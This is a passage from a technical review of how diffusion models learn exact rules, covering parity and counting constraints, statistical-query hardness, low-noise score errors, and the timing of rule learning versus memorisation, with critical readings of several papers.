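
Noise turns each patch x into αx + βε, where ε is standard random noise and the ratio β/α corresponds to σ. Han and colleagues work out the true score for the two noisy patches, written here as y₁ and y₂:

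- first patch: −y₁/β² + (α/β²) · m · u
- second patch: −y₂/β² + (α/β²) · (1 − m) · v

Here m is the best estimate of ζ given both noisy patches. Since m and 1 − m sum to one, the coefficients of u and v sum to α/β² for every input, so the rule is built into the score.

The network in the theorem has one hidden layer. For patch p, it computes

s_p = −y_p/β² + the sum over its neurons of f(w · y_p) w

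where w holds the weights of one neuron and f is a polynomial. Every patch has its own neurons, and they receive only that patch. To test the network, Han and colleagues remove the first term, take the coefficients of u and v in what remains and add them together. They call the sum ψ (psi). The *rule-conforming error* is the average of (ψ − α/β²)², so it is zero only if the network's two coefficients always have the correct sum.

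The theorem gives a lower bound on this error wherever gradient descent converges. Training can change the weights only in the directions of the feature and the random starting weights. Once a neuron responds to u, it also responds to any noise along u. That noise makes the coefficient of u fluctuate, and the second patch's neurons cannot compensate because they have no access to the first patch. The bound is positive if the response isn't constant and the patches have many more dimensions than the network has neurons.

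For the simplest network, with one linear neuron per patch, a second theorem splits the error into bias and variance. The average of ψ is wrong by a constant amount, and ψ also fluctuates by a constant amount. Han and colleagues confirmed the error numerically with patches of 100 dimensions, 20 neurons per patch and four choices of f.

### The loss or the network?

The network in the theorem must fail because it has to treat each patch alone. Suppose that after noise, the first patch on its own suggests ζ = 0.6, and the second suggests 1 − ζ = 0.5, or ζ = 0.5. Both patches carry information about the same ζ, so if all values of ζ are about equally common, the best joint estimate is halfway between the two, m = 0.55. The true coefficients are then proportional to 0.55 and 0.45, which sum to one. The network can do no better than about 0.6 and 0.5, which sum to 1.1.

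The network has no connection between the two patches, and the theorem shows that such a network cannot represent the dependence. A different loss function would not help, and neither would different weights, except in the degenerate case where the coefficients don't depend on the input.

Among all possible functions, the true score minimises the denoising loss, and its rule-conforming error is zero. Han and colleagues derive this identity before they introduce the network. The theorem therefore does not establish that the loss conflicts with the rule. With a finite training set, a different function minimises the loss, but it also follows the rule. *Analytic Theories of Creativity and Generalization in Diffusion Models* notes that an optimal solution exists for any fixed training set, and Wang and colleagues explain that the objective converges to the distribution of the training examples,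 all of which obey the rule.

The printed loss also contains a mistake. It compares the network's output with the noise ε, but an output meant to be the score should match −ε/β. Even an unrestricted network that minimised the printed loss would fail the test, because it would estimate the noise instead of the score. The proof uses the same target, so the mistake affects its exact constants. With the target corrected, the simplest network still has both bias and variance, and the main conclusion stands. The bias comes from the linear neuron. If the network could compute any function of each patch separately, only the variance would remain.

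The theorem also fits the experiments less well than it first appears. Sampling with separate scores and separate noise for each patch makes the generated patches statistically independent. If ζ is spread evenly between 0.2 and 0.8, the two lengths would sum to one only on average, with a standard deviation of about 0.24, and a strong first patch would be no more likely than a weak one to come with a weak second patch. Such a network would miss both the coarse relation and the fine one. The trained U-Net, however, did relate the shadow to the sun, and its self-attention layers connect distant regions directly. Han and colleagues count the discovery of u and v as success on the coarse rule, but this only means that both features are present, and their coarse rule for the shadows required more than that.

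The numerical check is also limited to four noise levels, corresponding to σ between 0.7 and 2.0. Because ζ lies between 0 and 1, noise of that size hides most of the signal, so the check omits the low noise levels, where a small deviation is easiest to detect.

The parity experiments are direct evidence against a general conflict between the denoising loss and exact rules. Wang and colleagues trained transformers with this loss, and the models followed the parity rule almost perfectly for groups of up to four cells. They could not have done so if the loss were incompatible with exact rules. Their failures on larger groups have to do with how gradient descent searches for such rules.

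### Errors close to the data

If fine rules depend on low noise, learning them depends on how accurate trained networks are at low noise. In *Diffusion models under low-noise regime*, Pavlova and Wei (2025) split a collection of celebrity portraits into separate sets of 100,000 and trained one network on each. Earlier work had found that two such networks produce nearly the same face when they start from the same pure noise. Pavlova and Wei instead added a small amount of noise to real portraits and compared the directions in which the two networks moved them. At σ = 1 the directions were almost identical. At σ = 0.001 their cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for unrelated ones, was only 0.55.

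The networks were also poor at removing faint noise. At σ = 0.05, they brought the portrait hardly any closer to the original, and at lower levels their output was further from the original than the noisy version was. The training loss partly explains this. These networks were trained to minimize the squared error of the clean image, over 6,400 pixels. A network that returned its input unchanged would have a squared error of just 0.0064 at σ = 0.001, compared with 6,400 at σ = 1, so better accuracy at the lowest noise levels barely reduces the loss. Networks that Pavlova and Wei trained to estimate the score directly also diverged at low noise, but less.

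The true score for portraits is unknown, so comparing two networks that disagree doesn't reveal which is wrong. Pavlova and Wei therefore also used clouds of points in two dimensions, where they could calculate the score exactly. All their networks did well on separate round clusters. On long thin clusters, the network trained on clean images made large errors in the sparse ends. On clusters arranged in a spiral, all three types of network moved points straight towards the centre, cutting across the curve, even with 100,000 training points. Most points still ended up in dense regions, though often by the wrong route.

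Li, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *When Scores Learn Geometry*, reach a conclusion that sounds like the opposite. They assume that the data lie on a smooth surface of low dimension inside the space of all possible images. The shadow pictures are roughly like this, since a few numbers for positions and colours determine the whole picture. On this view, obeying the rule means being on the surface, and getting the proportions right means visiting its parts as often as the data do. For a small noise level σ, the logarithm of the noisy density at a point x near the surface is

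−(distance to the surface)²/(2σ²) + ln(density at the nearest surface point) + other terms

The other terms depend on σ alone or on the curvature of the surface, apart from a remainder that goes to zero as σ does. The first term has the same form as the KL divergence above, with the distance in place of δ. It grows without limit as σ falls, while the density term stays the same size.

Li and colleagues use this to prove that the generated samples gather on the surface as σ goes to zero if the error in the score grows more slowly than 1/σ². Recovering the density as well requires the error to go to zero. If the error stays constant, the samples can have any smooth density on the surface.

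For example, at σ = 0.01, the pull towards the surface is 10,000 times the distance from it. A constant score error of 5 pointing away from the surface shifts the balance point by 5/10,000, or 0.0005, which is too small to notice. The same error along the surface changes the log density by 5 over a distance of 1, which makes one end about 150 times too common relative to the other. Li and colleagues trained a network on points from an ellipse and sampled from the network at σ = 0.01. Even in this simple case, the samples' density was far from the data's.

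Both papers can be right because they judge the same error by different standards. Noise of level σ moves a picture with 6,400 pixels by a distance of about 80σ, and the true score at that point has a length of about 80/σ. If a network's error is as long as the score itself, it still grows more slowly than 1/σ² as σ shrinks, so it satisfies the condition for samples to gather on the surface. The error could leave samples about 80σ from the surface, which is 0.08 at σ = 0.001 and goes to zero as σ does. Two networks can therefore disagree badly at low noise, as Pavlova and Wei found, while both produce pictures very near the surface.

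If a network ignores a fine rule and accepts any shadow length, its score has no pull towards the correct length. For a picture at a distance y from the surface, the missing pull is y/σ², which is an error of the order that the theorem excludes. The result of Li and colleagues therefore implies that a model which gets shadow lengths wrong has a very large score error in one direction, but not that a diffusion model will get them right. The earlier calculation shows how such a large error can add so little to the training loss.

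Li and colleagues acknowledge other gaps between their theorem and practice. The theorem bounds the largest error anywhere in a region, whereas training reduces the average squared error. It also starts from the error of the final distribution and does not account for how errors build up during sampling. Real samplers stop at some small noise level, where a result about the limit of zero noise guarantees nothing. The assumption of a smooth surface may also fail, for instance in pictures with hard edges, where slightly lengthening a shadow changes a whole pixel at once.

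None of these experiments measured how strongly the network pulls a picture towards a stated rule. The comparison method of Pavlova and Wei could measure this for the shadow pictures. One could draw a picture whose shadow is slightly too long, add faint noise and have the trained network remove the noise. If the shadow came back shorter, the network would have learned something of the exact relation, and the errors in the pictures it generates would have to arise elsewhere in sampling. If the shadow kept its wrong length, the network would have learned a surface with one dimension too many.

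## Why are rules that join many elements hard to detect?

A parity rule over 36 cells and a rule that fixes the number of positive cells both involve the whole picture. Wang and colleagues found that diffusion models learned the counting rule about as quickly as a parity rule on pairs, whereas none of their models learned parity on groups of nine or more. The difficulty of learning a rule therefore depends less on how many cells it joins than on how much a model can learn about it from only a few cells at a time.

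### Counting and parity

Let a picture have d cells, each worth +1 or −1. Under the counting rule, exactly K cells are +1, and all such arrangements are equally likely. The sum of the cells is then always 2K − d, so its variance is zero. The variance of a sum is the total of the individual variances plus the covariances of all ordered pairs. By symmetry, every cell has the same variance v and every pair has the same covariance c, so

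0 = d · v + d(d − 1) · c, which gives c = −v/(d − 1)

For d = 36 and K = 18, v is 1 and c is −1/35. The value of c can be checked by counting. If one cell is +1, then 17 of the other 35 are +1 and 18 are −1, so their average is −1/35.

Suppose a group of G cells follows a parity rule that allows only patterns with an even number of −1s, all equally likely. If any m of the cells, with m < G, are fixed at any values, the remaining G − m cells have 2^(G−m) possible patterns. Exactly half of these satisfy the rule, because flipping any one of the remaining cells switches the total number of −1s between even and odd. This count doesn't depend on the values of the m fixed cells, so all patterns on those cells are equally common, as if each cell were a fair coin toss.

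Under the parity rule, no proper subset of a group's G cells shows any trace of the rule. The product of all G cells is always +1, but the product of any smaller selection averages zero, so every pair has zero covariance if G is at least 3. The interaction order is therefore G for parity, but only 2 for the counting rule with K = 18.

### What the pairs reveal

Suppose a learner knows only the average of each cell and the covariance of each pair. Under the counting rule, it can add up the whole covariance table, get zero and conclude that the sum of the cells never varies. It can then add up the averages to find that sum. Since every cell is +1 or −1, the sum determines how many cells are +1, which is the complete rule.

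Each covariance has a size of only 1/35, and in 4,096 pictures chance moves the estimate by about 1/64, more than half of that. But the sum is constant in any sample, so these errors cancel exactly when the learner adds up the table of covariances. Under a parity rule with groups of three or more, the true table is the same as for random cells, with ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere, so more pictures only bring the off-diagonal estimates closer to zero.

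This matters for diffusion models because well-trained ones behave much like a model with a linear score, according to work that Wang and colleagues review, and a linear score captures only averages and covariances. The best linear denoiser corrects any deviation in the sum under the counting rule, but under parity it just multiplies each cell by 1/(1 + σ²), regardless of the other cells.

A linear score would not be enough to follow the counting rule, because it generates intermediate values instead of +1s and −1s. After rounding, about 22 per cent of its pictures would have exactly 18 positive cells, compared with 13 per cent for coin tosses. Training can build on this improvement, but a linear score gives no such improvement for parity.

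Wang and colleagues describe the difference through an energy, a function that is lowest when a picture obeys the rule. For counting, a suitable penalty is half the square of the sum's deviation from 2K − d. Its derivative is that deviation, so every cell receives the same push, and a network only has to add. For parity, the penalty is ½(x₁x₂…x_G − 1)². When all cells are +1 or −1, its derivative with respect to cell i is

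xᵢ − (the product of the other G − 1 cells)

Following this derivative downhill moves each cell towards the product of the others, so the network has to multiply G − 1 values together.

Noise makes this product a weak clue. Let h be the best guess for a cell from its own noisy value, on a scale from −1 to +1, and let P be the product of these guesses for the other cells in the group. The best guess that also uses the rule is (h + P)/(1 + hP). Suppose the noise leaves each of the other cells 90 per cent certain, so that its guess has magnitude 0.8. In a group of three, P has magnitude 0.64, and the other cells alone predict the remaining one with 82 per cent certainty. The certainty drops to 66 per cent in a group of six and to 52 per cent, close to chance, in a group of 16. With less noise, the clue becomes reliable, but by then the cell's own noisy value is enough to identify it.

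### Learning from averages

Kearns (1998), in *Efficient Noise-Tolerant Learning From Statistical Queries*, proved that parity is hard for a much stronger learner than one limited to pairs. Each example is a string of n bits, labeled with the parity of an unknown subset of the bits. The learner submits statistical queries, such as "How often is the label 1 while bits 3 and 7 differ?", and receives each probability to within a stated tolerance, but never sees individual examples. A query may involve all the bits at once. Kearns counts a learner as efficient if its running time and the precision it requires grow no faster than some power of n.

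The proof takes one query and considers its true answer for every possible subset. Each answer is an average over all 2ⁿ bit strings. If the subset is random, the labels of two different strings behave like separate coin tosses, so the average hardly depends on the subset. Kearns shows that the variance of the answer across subsets is at most 1/2^(n+2). Whoever answers the learner's queries could therefore give the same answer for nearly every subset and stay within the tolerance.

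With n = 36 and a tolerance of 0.01, a default answer to a query would be outside the tolerance for at most 2,500 of the roughly 69 billion subsets, so each such answer rules out at most 2,500. Ruling out every subset but the correct one could take about 27 million queries, and this number grows exponentially with n.

The result assumes uniformly random bit strings and a learner that receives only approximate averages. It needs no unproven assumption about what computers can do quickly. But it doesn't prove that parity is unlearnable, and Kearns notes that individual examples without errors make the problem easy. Write each bit as 0 or 1, and let sᵢ be 1 if bit i belongs to the hidden subset and 0 otherwise. An example with bits b₁ to bₙ then gives the equation

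s₁b₁ + s₂b₂ + … + sₙbₙ = label (counting 1 + 1 as 0)

Somewhat more than n examples usually determine all the unknowns, and eliminating one unknown at a time finds them quickly. This method also works for pictures without labels, where the right-hand side is always zero because each group has an even number of −1s. A few dozen of the 4,096 training pictures in the parity experiment would normally be enough to work out the groups.

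Gaussian elimination can fail to recover a parity rule if even one label is wrong. But a problem that is hard for statistical queries can still be learnable from noisy examples. *Noise-Tolerant Learning, the Parity Problem, and the Statistical Query Model* (2000) gives an algorithm that learns parity from randomly corrupted labels in slightly less than exponential time. The algorithm is efficient when the parity involves only the first O(log n · log log n) of the n input bits, a restricted class that statistical queries cannot learn efficiently.

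### How gradient descent finds a parity

Neural networks learn by following gradients, not by solving equations by elimination. A gradient is an average over a batch of examples, so it is similar to the answer to a statistical query. *Hidden Progress in Deep Learning* (Barak, Edelman and colleagues, 2022) studied labels that are the parity of k bits out of n. If the gradients contain a constant amount of noise, the known lower bound for any network is n^Ω(k) computational steps, with an exponent that grows in proportion to k.

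A rule that joins many elements can be hard to find even when there is enough data to identify it. There are 1,947,792 ways to choose 6 bits out of 36, and since each label supplies at most one bit of information, about 21 labels could in principle distinguish them all. But a guess with five of the six bits right predicts the label correctly half the time, the same as a guess with none right, so accuracy doesn't improve as the search gets closer.

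Barak and colleagues nevertheless found that ordinary training could solve small cases. They trained many kinds of network on strings of 10, 20 and 30 bits with hidden parities of two, three and four bits. For at least one learning rate, at least a fifth of the runs reached perfect accuracy within 100,000 steps. The error typically stayed flat for a long time and then fell abruptly.

Barak and colleagues conclude that the networks make steady progress that the error does not show, although the pattern looks like a random search that eventually gets lucky. If the search were random, some runs should have succeeded near the start, but none did in a million trials. The time to success also depended mainly on the network's starting weights and hardly on which examples it received.

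A common type of neuron is active when a weighted sum of all the bits is large enough, so its activity can be slightly correlated with a parity of several bits. The gradient for the weight on bit i depends on the average of the label times bit i while the neuron is active. If bit i is one of the k bits in the hidden set, the multiplication cancels it and leaves a parity of k − 1 bits. If it isn't, the result is a parity of k + 1 bits. The neuron's activity is usually more strongly correlated with the smaller parity, so the weights on the relevant bits get slightly larger gradients. Barak and colleagues call this difference in correlation a Fourier gap. They prove that an idealised network's error is at least 49 per cent for nearly all of the training time before it converges.

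Training time grew faster on larger problems than on small ones. The main theoretical results assume labelled examples, uniformly random bits and fresh examples at every step. A diffusion model has no labels, but each cell in the parity pictures acts much like one because it equals the product of the others in its group. For each cell, the network has to find the other G − 1 cells in its group among the remaining 35. There are 595 possible sets for groups of three, 324,632 for groups of six and about 23.5 million for groups of nine. The diffusion model must also handle noisy cells and a fixed training set, though what it learns about one group can help with others. The theory therefore doesn't predict exactly where a diffusion model will fail, but it explains why difficulty should rise so steeply with group size.

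### Parentheses and handwritten digits

Lu and colleagues tested whether diffusion models learn such rules from pictures of symbols. In their parenthesis task, each picture shows 8 or 16 parentheses with an even number of each kind, which is a single parity rule over all the symbols. They trained a U-Net with attention layers on half of the 128 valid sequences of length 8, or on 5 per cent of the 32,768 valid sequences of length 16. They then used a character-recognition program to read the generated pictures.

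The U-Net soon drew clear parentheses, but half of its sequences broke the rule, the same share as random sequences would. At length 16, its accuracy was still no better than chance when training ended. At length 8, it eventually reproduced much of its training set, but about a quarter of its pictures were still wrong.

In the other task, each picture has a handwritten digit in each corner, and the two rows must have equal sums. Of the 670 valid combinations, Lu and colleagues kept 200 out of the training set. About 90 per cent of the pictures from a diffusion transformer (DiT) satisfied the rule, compared with 20.6 per cent from the U-Net. But for both networks, fewer than 0.5 per cent of the pictures showed a valid combination missing from the training set.

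A model that had learned the rule and used all combinations equally would produce these missing combinations in about 30 per cent of its pictures. Even four digits picked at random would form one of them 2 per cent of the time. The transformer's 90 per cent is therefore evidence that it recalled combinations, even though it drew the digits afresh. The U-Net's result is stranger, because a model that generated its digits mostly independently of one another should have produced the missing combinations more often than it did.

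Wang and colleagues didn't run an equally direct test for small groups in their parity experiments. They report that, for groups of up to 12 cells, most of the correct groups their models generated also appeared in the training data, but this was almost inevitable. Groups of six have only 32 valid patterns, and 4,096 pictures contain 24,576 such groups, so the training set includes every pattern many times. Even for groups of 12, it includes nearly all of the 2,048 valid patterns. The models did combine familiar groups into new pictures, but within a group, they could have succeeded either by calculating parity or by memorizing the permitted patterns.

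### Measuring how local a network is

To see whether a network coordinates its symbols, Lu and colleagues defined the local dependency ratio (LDR). They choose a region of the picture, such as the quarter with the first digit, and calculate how much the network's output there changes when each input pixel changes slightly. The ratio is

LDR = average of (squared sensitivities to pixels inside the region) / (squared sensitivities to all pixels)

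A ratio of 1 means the network processes the region without using the rest of the picture. If the network were equally sensitive to every pixel, the ratio for one quarter of the picture would be 0.25.

The U-Net's ratio stayed above 0.75, whereas the transformer's started high but fell between 30,000 and 50,000 training steps, while its share of correct sums rose. Lu and colleagues interpret the fall as a sign of memorisation, because a network that reproduces a stored combination must also coordinate its four digits. A low ratio therefore doesn't show that a network has learned the rule. At low noise, the correct way to clean up a digit is mostly local, so a high ratio isn't always a fault.

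Their theoretical analysis explains why training might begin this way. It concerns a network with one hidden layer and data in which each symbol is +1 or −1 equally often and every pair is independent. Suppose the neurons that clean up symbol i take input only from symbol i. The gradient for a new connection from another symbol k is the average product of three factors: the error on symbol i, whether the neuron is active, and the noisy value of symbol k. The first two depend only on symbol i and its noise. Symbol k is independent of both and averages zero, so the gradient is zero. A network that starts completely local therefore stays local, with an LDR of 1. At best, it produces each symbol correctly on its own but breaks the parity rule half the time.

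Real networks start with random connections, so Lu and colleagues add a second theorem for wide networks with very small starting weights. Early in training, neurons that respond to their own symbol grow fastest, and because this growth is exponential, they soon dominate. The proof replaces the loss with an approximation that is accurate only while the network's output is close to zero, so it shows how a network can become almost local but not that it stays that way.

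The counting rule violates the assumption behind both theorems. If symbol i is +1, symbol k averages −1/35, so the gradient for a connection between them is generally not zero, and training moves the network away from purely local processing. But the theorems apply equally to parity over three symbols and over 16, so they don't explain why transformers learned parity over the smaller groups but not the larger ones. The search problem that Barak and colleagues analyse does depend on group size.

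The theorems don't cover the digit task, because any two of its digits are correlated. If each lower digit is replaced by nine minus that digit, the rule becomes that the four digits must total 18. The formula for the counting rule, with d = 4, then gives a correlation of −1/3 between any two of them. For the original digits, the correlation is −1/3 between the two upper digits and +1/3 between an upper and a lower digit. These correlations are far stronger than the −1/35 that was sufficient for the counting rule, so the U-Net's failure must have another cause. One possibility is that the correlations are between the digits' values, which the network can only infer from varied handwriting.

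Lu and colleagues also trained models on pictures of 1,000 common English words and 1,000 Chinese characters, whose parts are not independent. The models still went through the same stages, producing first blurred shapes, then clear letters or strokes in meaningless combinations, and finally copies of the training data. So models can go through a stage of local processing even when pairs of parts are not independent, though independence between pairs makes it harder for them to move past that stage.

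### Which puzzle rules diffusion models learned

Before the parity experiments, Wang, Shang and Sompolinsky (2024), in *Diverse capability and scaling of diffusion and auto-regressive models*, had found uneven results across abstract rules. They used a version of Raven's Progressive Matrices, an intelligence test in which each puzzle has three rows of three panels and one rule governs every row. Each panel holds up to nine objects, each with a shape, a size and a colour. They encoded the objects as whole numbers so that the models didn't have to draw them.

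The 40 rules included "the shape stays constant", "the number of objects rises by one" and "the third size is the sum of the first two". The models trained on 35 of them, usually with 4,000 puzzles per rule, and then generated complete puzzles from scratch. Wang, Shang and Sompolinsky counted a puzzle as consistent if the same rule held in all three rows. The best diffusion model made 70.9 per cent of its puzzles consistent, and the best autoregressive model 34.6 per cent. Copying does not explain the result for diffusion models. One of them generated 800,000 puzzles during training, and no complete puzzle or row matched the training set.

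The diffusion models did better than the autoregressive models on progressions and sums of attributes, and on rules about the number and position of objects, but they rarely produced puzzles that followed logical rules on sets of attributes. One such rule is exclusive or (XOR) for shapes, where the third panel contains exactly the shapes that appear in one of the first two panels but not in both. If the first panel has circles and triangles and the second has triangles and squares, the third must have circles and squares.

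XOR is a parity rule because each shape must appear in either none or two of the three panels. In their later work, Wang and colleagues cite the failure on XOR as an example of diffusion models' difficulty with many-way interactions. The 2024 experiments did not test this explanation, and it is incomplete because each shape links only three panels, and diffusion models learned parity rules on groups of three cells.

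Pairs of panels also carry more information than under a pure parity rule. Suppose the second panel contains triangles with probability q. The third panel then contains them with probability 1 − q if the first does, and with probability q if the first does not. The first and third panels are therefore correlated unless q is one half. The rules OR and AND were also difficult, although pairs of panels give clear clues to them. Under OR, for example, the third panel always contains triangles if the first does.

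These logical rules all concern sets. A model has to establish whether each of seven shapes appears anywhere among up to nine objects before it can compare panels. It also learns each rule from a small part of a mixed training set. Either factor could account for some of the failures. The autoregressive models were worse overall than the diffusion models but produced the logical attribute rules more often, so the difficulty also depends on how a model generates its output.

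## Do more data, larger models and longer training help?

If a parity rule is hard to learn only because gradient descent has to search for it, then longer training, a larger network or more examples might be enough. Wang and colleagues varied all three. Long training on a fixed set of pictures also leads the network to copy them, which lowers the violation rate just as learning the rule does, so they timed copying and learning separately.

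### Two times in one training run

For each group size, Wang and colleagues drew N different 36-cell pictures that obey the parity rule, and trained on no others. Their main network was a DiT with six layers and 16.5 million parameters, which trained for a million steps on batches of 256 pictures. With N = 4,096, it saw each picture about 62,500 times. At intervals they generated 2,048 pictures, always from the same starting noise, rounded each cell to +1 or −1, and looked for two events:

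- The rule-learning time is the first step at which more than 90 per cent of the generated pictures are valid in every group.
- The memorisation time is the first step at which more than 10 per cent of them are identical to a training picture.

Even a model that learned the rule perfectly would produce some training pictures by chance. Groups of two allow only 2¹⁸ = 262,144 valid pictures, so a perfect model trained on 65,536 of them would reproduce a training picture a quarter of the time. Wang and colleagues add this expected share to the 10 per cent threshold for their memorisation fits.

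In a run with groups of three and 4,096 pictures, the network learned the rule after roughly 10,000 steps and began to memorise after nearly 500,000. The interval between the two is called the innovation window, because the model then produces pictures that are both valid and new.

The starting noise was always the same, which made it possible to follow individual pictures through training. Nearly all switched from invalid to valid at about the same point. Copying spread much more gradually, and a picture could alternate between being new and being a copy. Late in training, some pictures became invalid again for a while.

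Wang and colleagues explain this relapse by mapping where the network sends noisy pictures. Two valid pictures differ in at least two cells, so between two close neighbours there are invalid pictures that differ from each by one cell. Before the network learns the rule, valid and invalid pictures attract noisy pictures equally. Afterwards, the valid ones attract them from further away. When the network starts to memorise, a training picture also attracts noisy pictures from regions where its valid neighbours used to attract them. A half-finished picture on its way to the training picture can then pass close to an invalid one and get stuck there once the noise is low, because at low noise the network still cleans up each cell on its own.

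Even generated pictures that weren't copies became more similar to the training set well before the memorisation time, differing from their nearest training picture in fewer cells. If novelty matters, this favours stopping training soon after the model learns the rule rather than just before it starts copying.

### What more examples change

With N = 4,096, the networks learned the rule in about 1,000 steps for groups of two, 10,000 for groups of three and 100,000 for groups of four. They did not learn it for groups of nine or more within a million steps. The number of pictures hardly affected these times. Between 1,024 and 65,536 pictures, the learning curves for groups of two and three were indistinguishable, and those for groups of four and six shifted slightly later.

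Wang and colleagues summarise the trend as a tenfold delay for each cell added to a group. At that rate, groups of six would need ten million steps, but the runs that learned them took around 100,000. The tenfold rule therefore describes only the three smallest group sizes, and we can't use it to predict how many steps groups of nine would need.

Memorisation followed the opposite pattern. It began at about the same step for every group size, whether or not the network had learned the rule, but depended strongly on the number of examples:

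memorisation time ≈ 35 · N^1.14

Doubling the training set therefore delays memorisation by a factor of about 2.2. For groups of six, this decides whether the network has time to find the rule before it starts copying:

| Training pictures | Memorisation time from the formula | Rule for groups of six |
|---|---|---|
| 1,024 | 95,000 steps | not learned |
| 2,048 | 208,000 steps | not learned |
| 4,096 | 459,000 steps | learned in two of three runs |
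| 8,192 and 16,384 | 1.0 and 2.2 million steps | learned |
| 65,536 | 10.8 million steps | learned in one of three runs |

With 1,024 pictures, memorisation starts about when successful runs would have learned the rule. With 2,048, successful runs should learn the rule some time before memorisation starts, although the pull towards the training pictures begins before copies reach 10 per cent. In the third run with 4,096 pictures, the network started to memorise without having learned the rule.

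The last row doesn't fit this explanation. With 65,536 pictures, two of the three runs still failed, even though memorisation would have begun long after training ended. More examples can keep memorisation from interfering, but whether a network finds the rule for groups of six also depends on chance, such as its random starting weights. Three runs are too few to say how often it succeeds.

A shortage of examples probably did not cause the failure on groups of nine, since 4,096 pictures contain each of the 256 permitted patterns about 64 times, enough for a network to learn them as a list. But all of these results come from one training recipe. For groups of six, networks never learned the rule at learning rates ten or more times higher than the standard one, and Wang and colleagues did not report a similar search for groups of nine.

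### Why memorisation waits for the size of the dataset

In *Bigger Isn't Always Memorizing*, Favero, Sclocchi and Wyart (2025) found nearly the same relation in natural data. They trained image networks with half a billion parameters on 2,048 to 16,384 small photographs, and language models on short passages from Wikipedia. In both cases, the number of training steps before copying began was roughly proportional to the number of examples.

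Their explanation is that the training loss is an average over all N examples, so anything a network must learn only to reproduce one example has a weight of 1/N, and the gradient towards it is N times weaker. Features that all the examples share keep their full weight. Favero and colleagues prove a version of this for kernel regression, a simplified form of learning with known equations, where fitting the detail around individual examples takes time at least proportional to N. Small neural networks behaved as the theory predicts.

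Wang and colleagues say that memorisation depends on how many times the network has seen each example. Their main experiments can't separate this from the number of training steps, because every step used 256 pictures. Favero and colleagues varied the batch size, and memorisation began after about the same number of steps even when every step used the whole training set. Memorisation therefore appears to depend on the number of steps rather than the number of repetitions.

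One recommendation is to stop training earlier when the dataset is smaller. A model trained on 16,384 photographs and stopped at its memorisation time produced no copies and achieved the best quality score of the run. Two models trained on separate sets of 2,048 celebrity portraits produced nearly identical faces from the same noise until memorisation began. They had learned something about portraits in general, but their agreement doesn't show that either had learned an exact rule, since both could make the same mistake.

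### Why larger networks speed up both times

Wang and colleagues also compared DiTs with 2.2, 16.5 and 129.5 million parameters. The larger networks learned each learnable parity rule sooner, but even the largest did not learn the rule for groups of nine. The larger networks also memorised sooner, while the smallest hardly memorised anything within a million steps. A larger network therefore doesn't necessarily have a longer innovation window, because the window both starts and ends earlier.

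Their tentative explanation is about how steeply a network's output can change with its input. Under a parity rule, flipping one cell reverses the value that the rest of the group implies for another cell, so the output must change sharply over a short distance. Memorisation needs even steeper changes, because the network must also separate a training picture from valid neighbours. These changes multiply from layer to layer, so training can reach a given steepness in a deeper network with a smaller change in each layer. For example, twelve layers that each stretch distances by a factor of 1.5 stretch them by a factor of about 130 in total, compared with 11 for six layers.

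This would explain both shifts, and why rule learning usually comes before memorisation. However, the three networks differ in width as well as depth, so the comparison doesn't show that depth is responsible. This explanation also gives no reason why the limit lies between groups of six and nine.

For large groups, the biggest networks reached higher accuracy, but mostly by copying training examples. Someone who measured only the violation rate would conclude that size had helped them learn the rule.

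### The same pictures as sequences

Autoregressive models go through the same two stages. Wang and colleagues wrote each picture as a sequence of 36 bits and trained transformers similar to GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, on the next-token loss. These models learned parity for groups of up to six, and larger groups again took longer. Their memorisation time was about

2.1 · N^0.97

With 4,096 sequences, memorisation began after roughly 6,700 steps, about 70 times sooner than in the diffusion models. It was also much more abrupt, and nearly every output was a copy within a few thousand steps after it began.

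The autoregressive models also learned the rule sooner, but the gain was smaller. For groups of six, runs took between 2,000 and 20,000 steps, a range that includes the typical memorisation time. Wang and colleagues suggest that a next-token model is trained on the same beginnings of sequences repeatedly, whereas a diffusion model is trained on each picture with fresh noise every time. A penalty on large weights delayed memorisation in the autoregressive models and, at a moderate strength, lengthened the window. It had little effect in the diffusion models.

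The loss at each position in a sequence shows whether the model is learning the rule or memorising the training data. They compared this loss on three sets of sequences: the training set, new valid sequences, and random sequences that ignore the rule. When the model learned the rule, it became better at predicting the last bit of each group in the valid sequences, which is the only bit the rule determines. When it began to memorise, the loss on training sequences fell below the loss on new valid ones from about the eleventh position onwards.

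Memorisation may appear there because few training sequences share the same beginning. With groups of six, ten of the first eleven bits are free, so there are 1,024 possible beginnings. If 4,096 training sequences are spread over these, about four share each beginning. A model that recalls those four can often predict the next bit better than chance, even when the rule does not determine it.

### Counting, Latin squares and Sudoku

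The diffusion models learned the counting rule in about 1,000 steps, and the time hardly depended on K, the required number of positive cells. They learned even faster when every row had to contain K positive cells. Memorisation started about as late as under the parity rules, which left a long window between learning the rule and memorising the training pictures. The smallest case, K = 3, is a weaker test of novelty because only 7,140 valid pictures exist and the training set contained 4,096 of them.

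In a Latin square, every symbol appears exactly once in each row and each column. Wang and colleagues trained networks on six-by-six squares and on a small Sudoku in which every symbol must also appear exactly once in each of six blocks. When only the rows had to be right, accuracy rose to nearly 100 per cent within about 1,000 steps. With columns included, the networks learned the rows first and the columns much later. They produced many new valid grids, but accuracy remained further from 100 per cent than under the binary rules, and Wang and colleagues lowered the rule-learning threshold to 85 per cent.

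Each constraint is easy to learn separately, so the delay seems to come from having to satisfy all of them in one grid. However, Sudoku grids reached high validity more reliably than Latin squares, despite having more constraints. The Sudoku grids also showed more copying, so the two results aren't directly comparable.

Wang and colleagues made their Latin squares by shuffling the rows, columns and symbols of a cyclic square, in which each row is the previous one shifted by one place. Shuffling a single six-by-six cyclic square gives 5,184,000 different squares, or 0.6 per cent of the 812,851,200 six-by-six Latin squares that exist. If they started from just one such square, as their description suggests, the training set satisfied a stricter rule than the one they tested. A network could then pass the test without having learned the stricter rule.

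When the networks represented each symbol as a single number, they memorised late in training. Giving each cell a separate yes-or-no value for each of the six symbols delayed memorisation, usually beyond the end of the run. Wang and colleagues attribute the delay to the larger distance between valid grids in the second format.

### A grammar with layered rules

Under a parity rule, a network's predictions don't improve until it finds the whole group of variables the rule depends on. In many other structures, small parts follow their own rules, as when letters form words and words form sentences. *How compositional generalization and creativity improve as diffusion models are trained* (Favero, Sclocchi and colleagues, 2025) studied such structures with the random hierarchy model, an artificial grammar.

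A string in this grammar starts as one hidden symbol. Each symbol expands into s symbols at the level below, using one of its m productions, chosen at random, and this continues for L levels. The symbols at the bottom form the visible string. Each level has a vocabulary of v symbols. The productions themselves are chosen at random in advance, and no two symbols share one, so each block of s symbols has only one possible parent.

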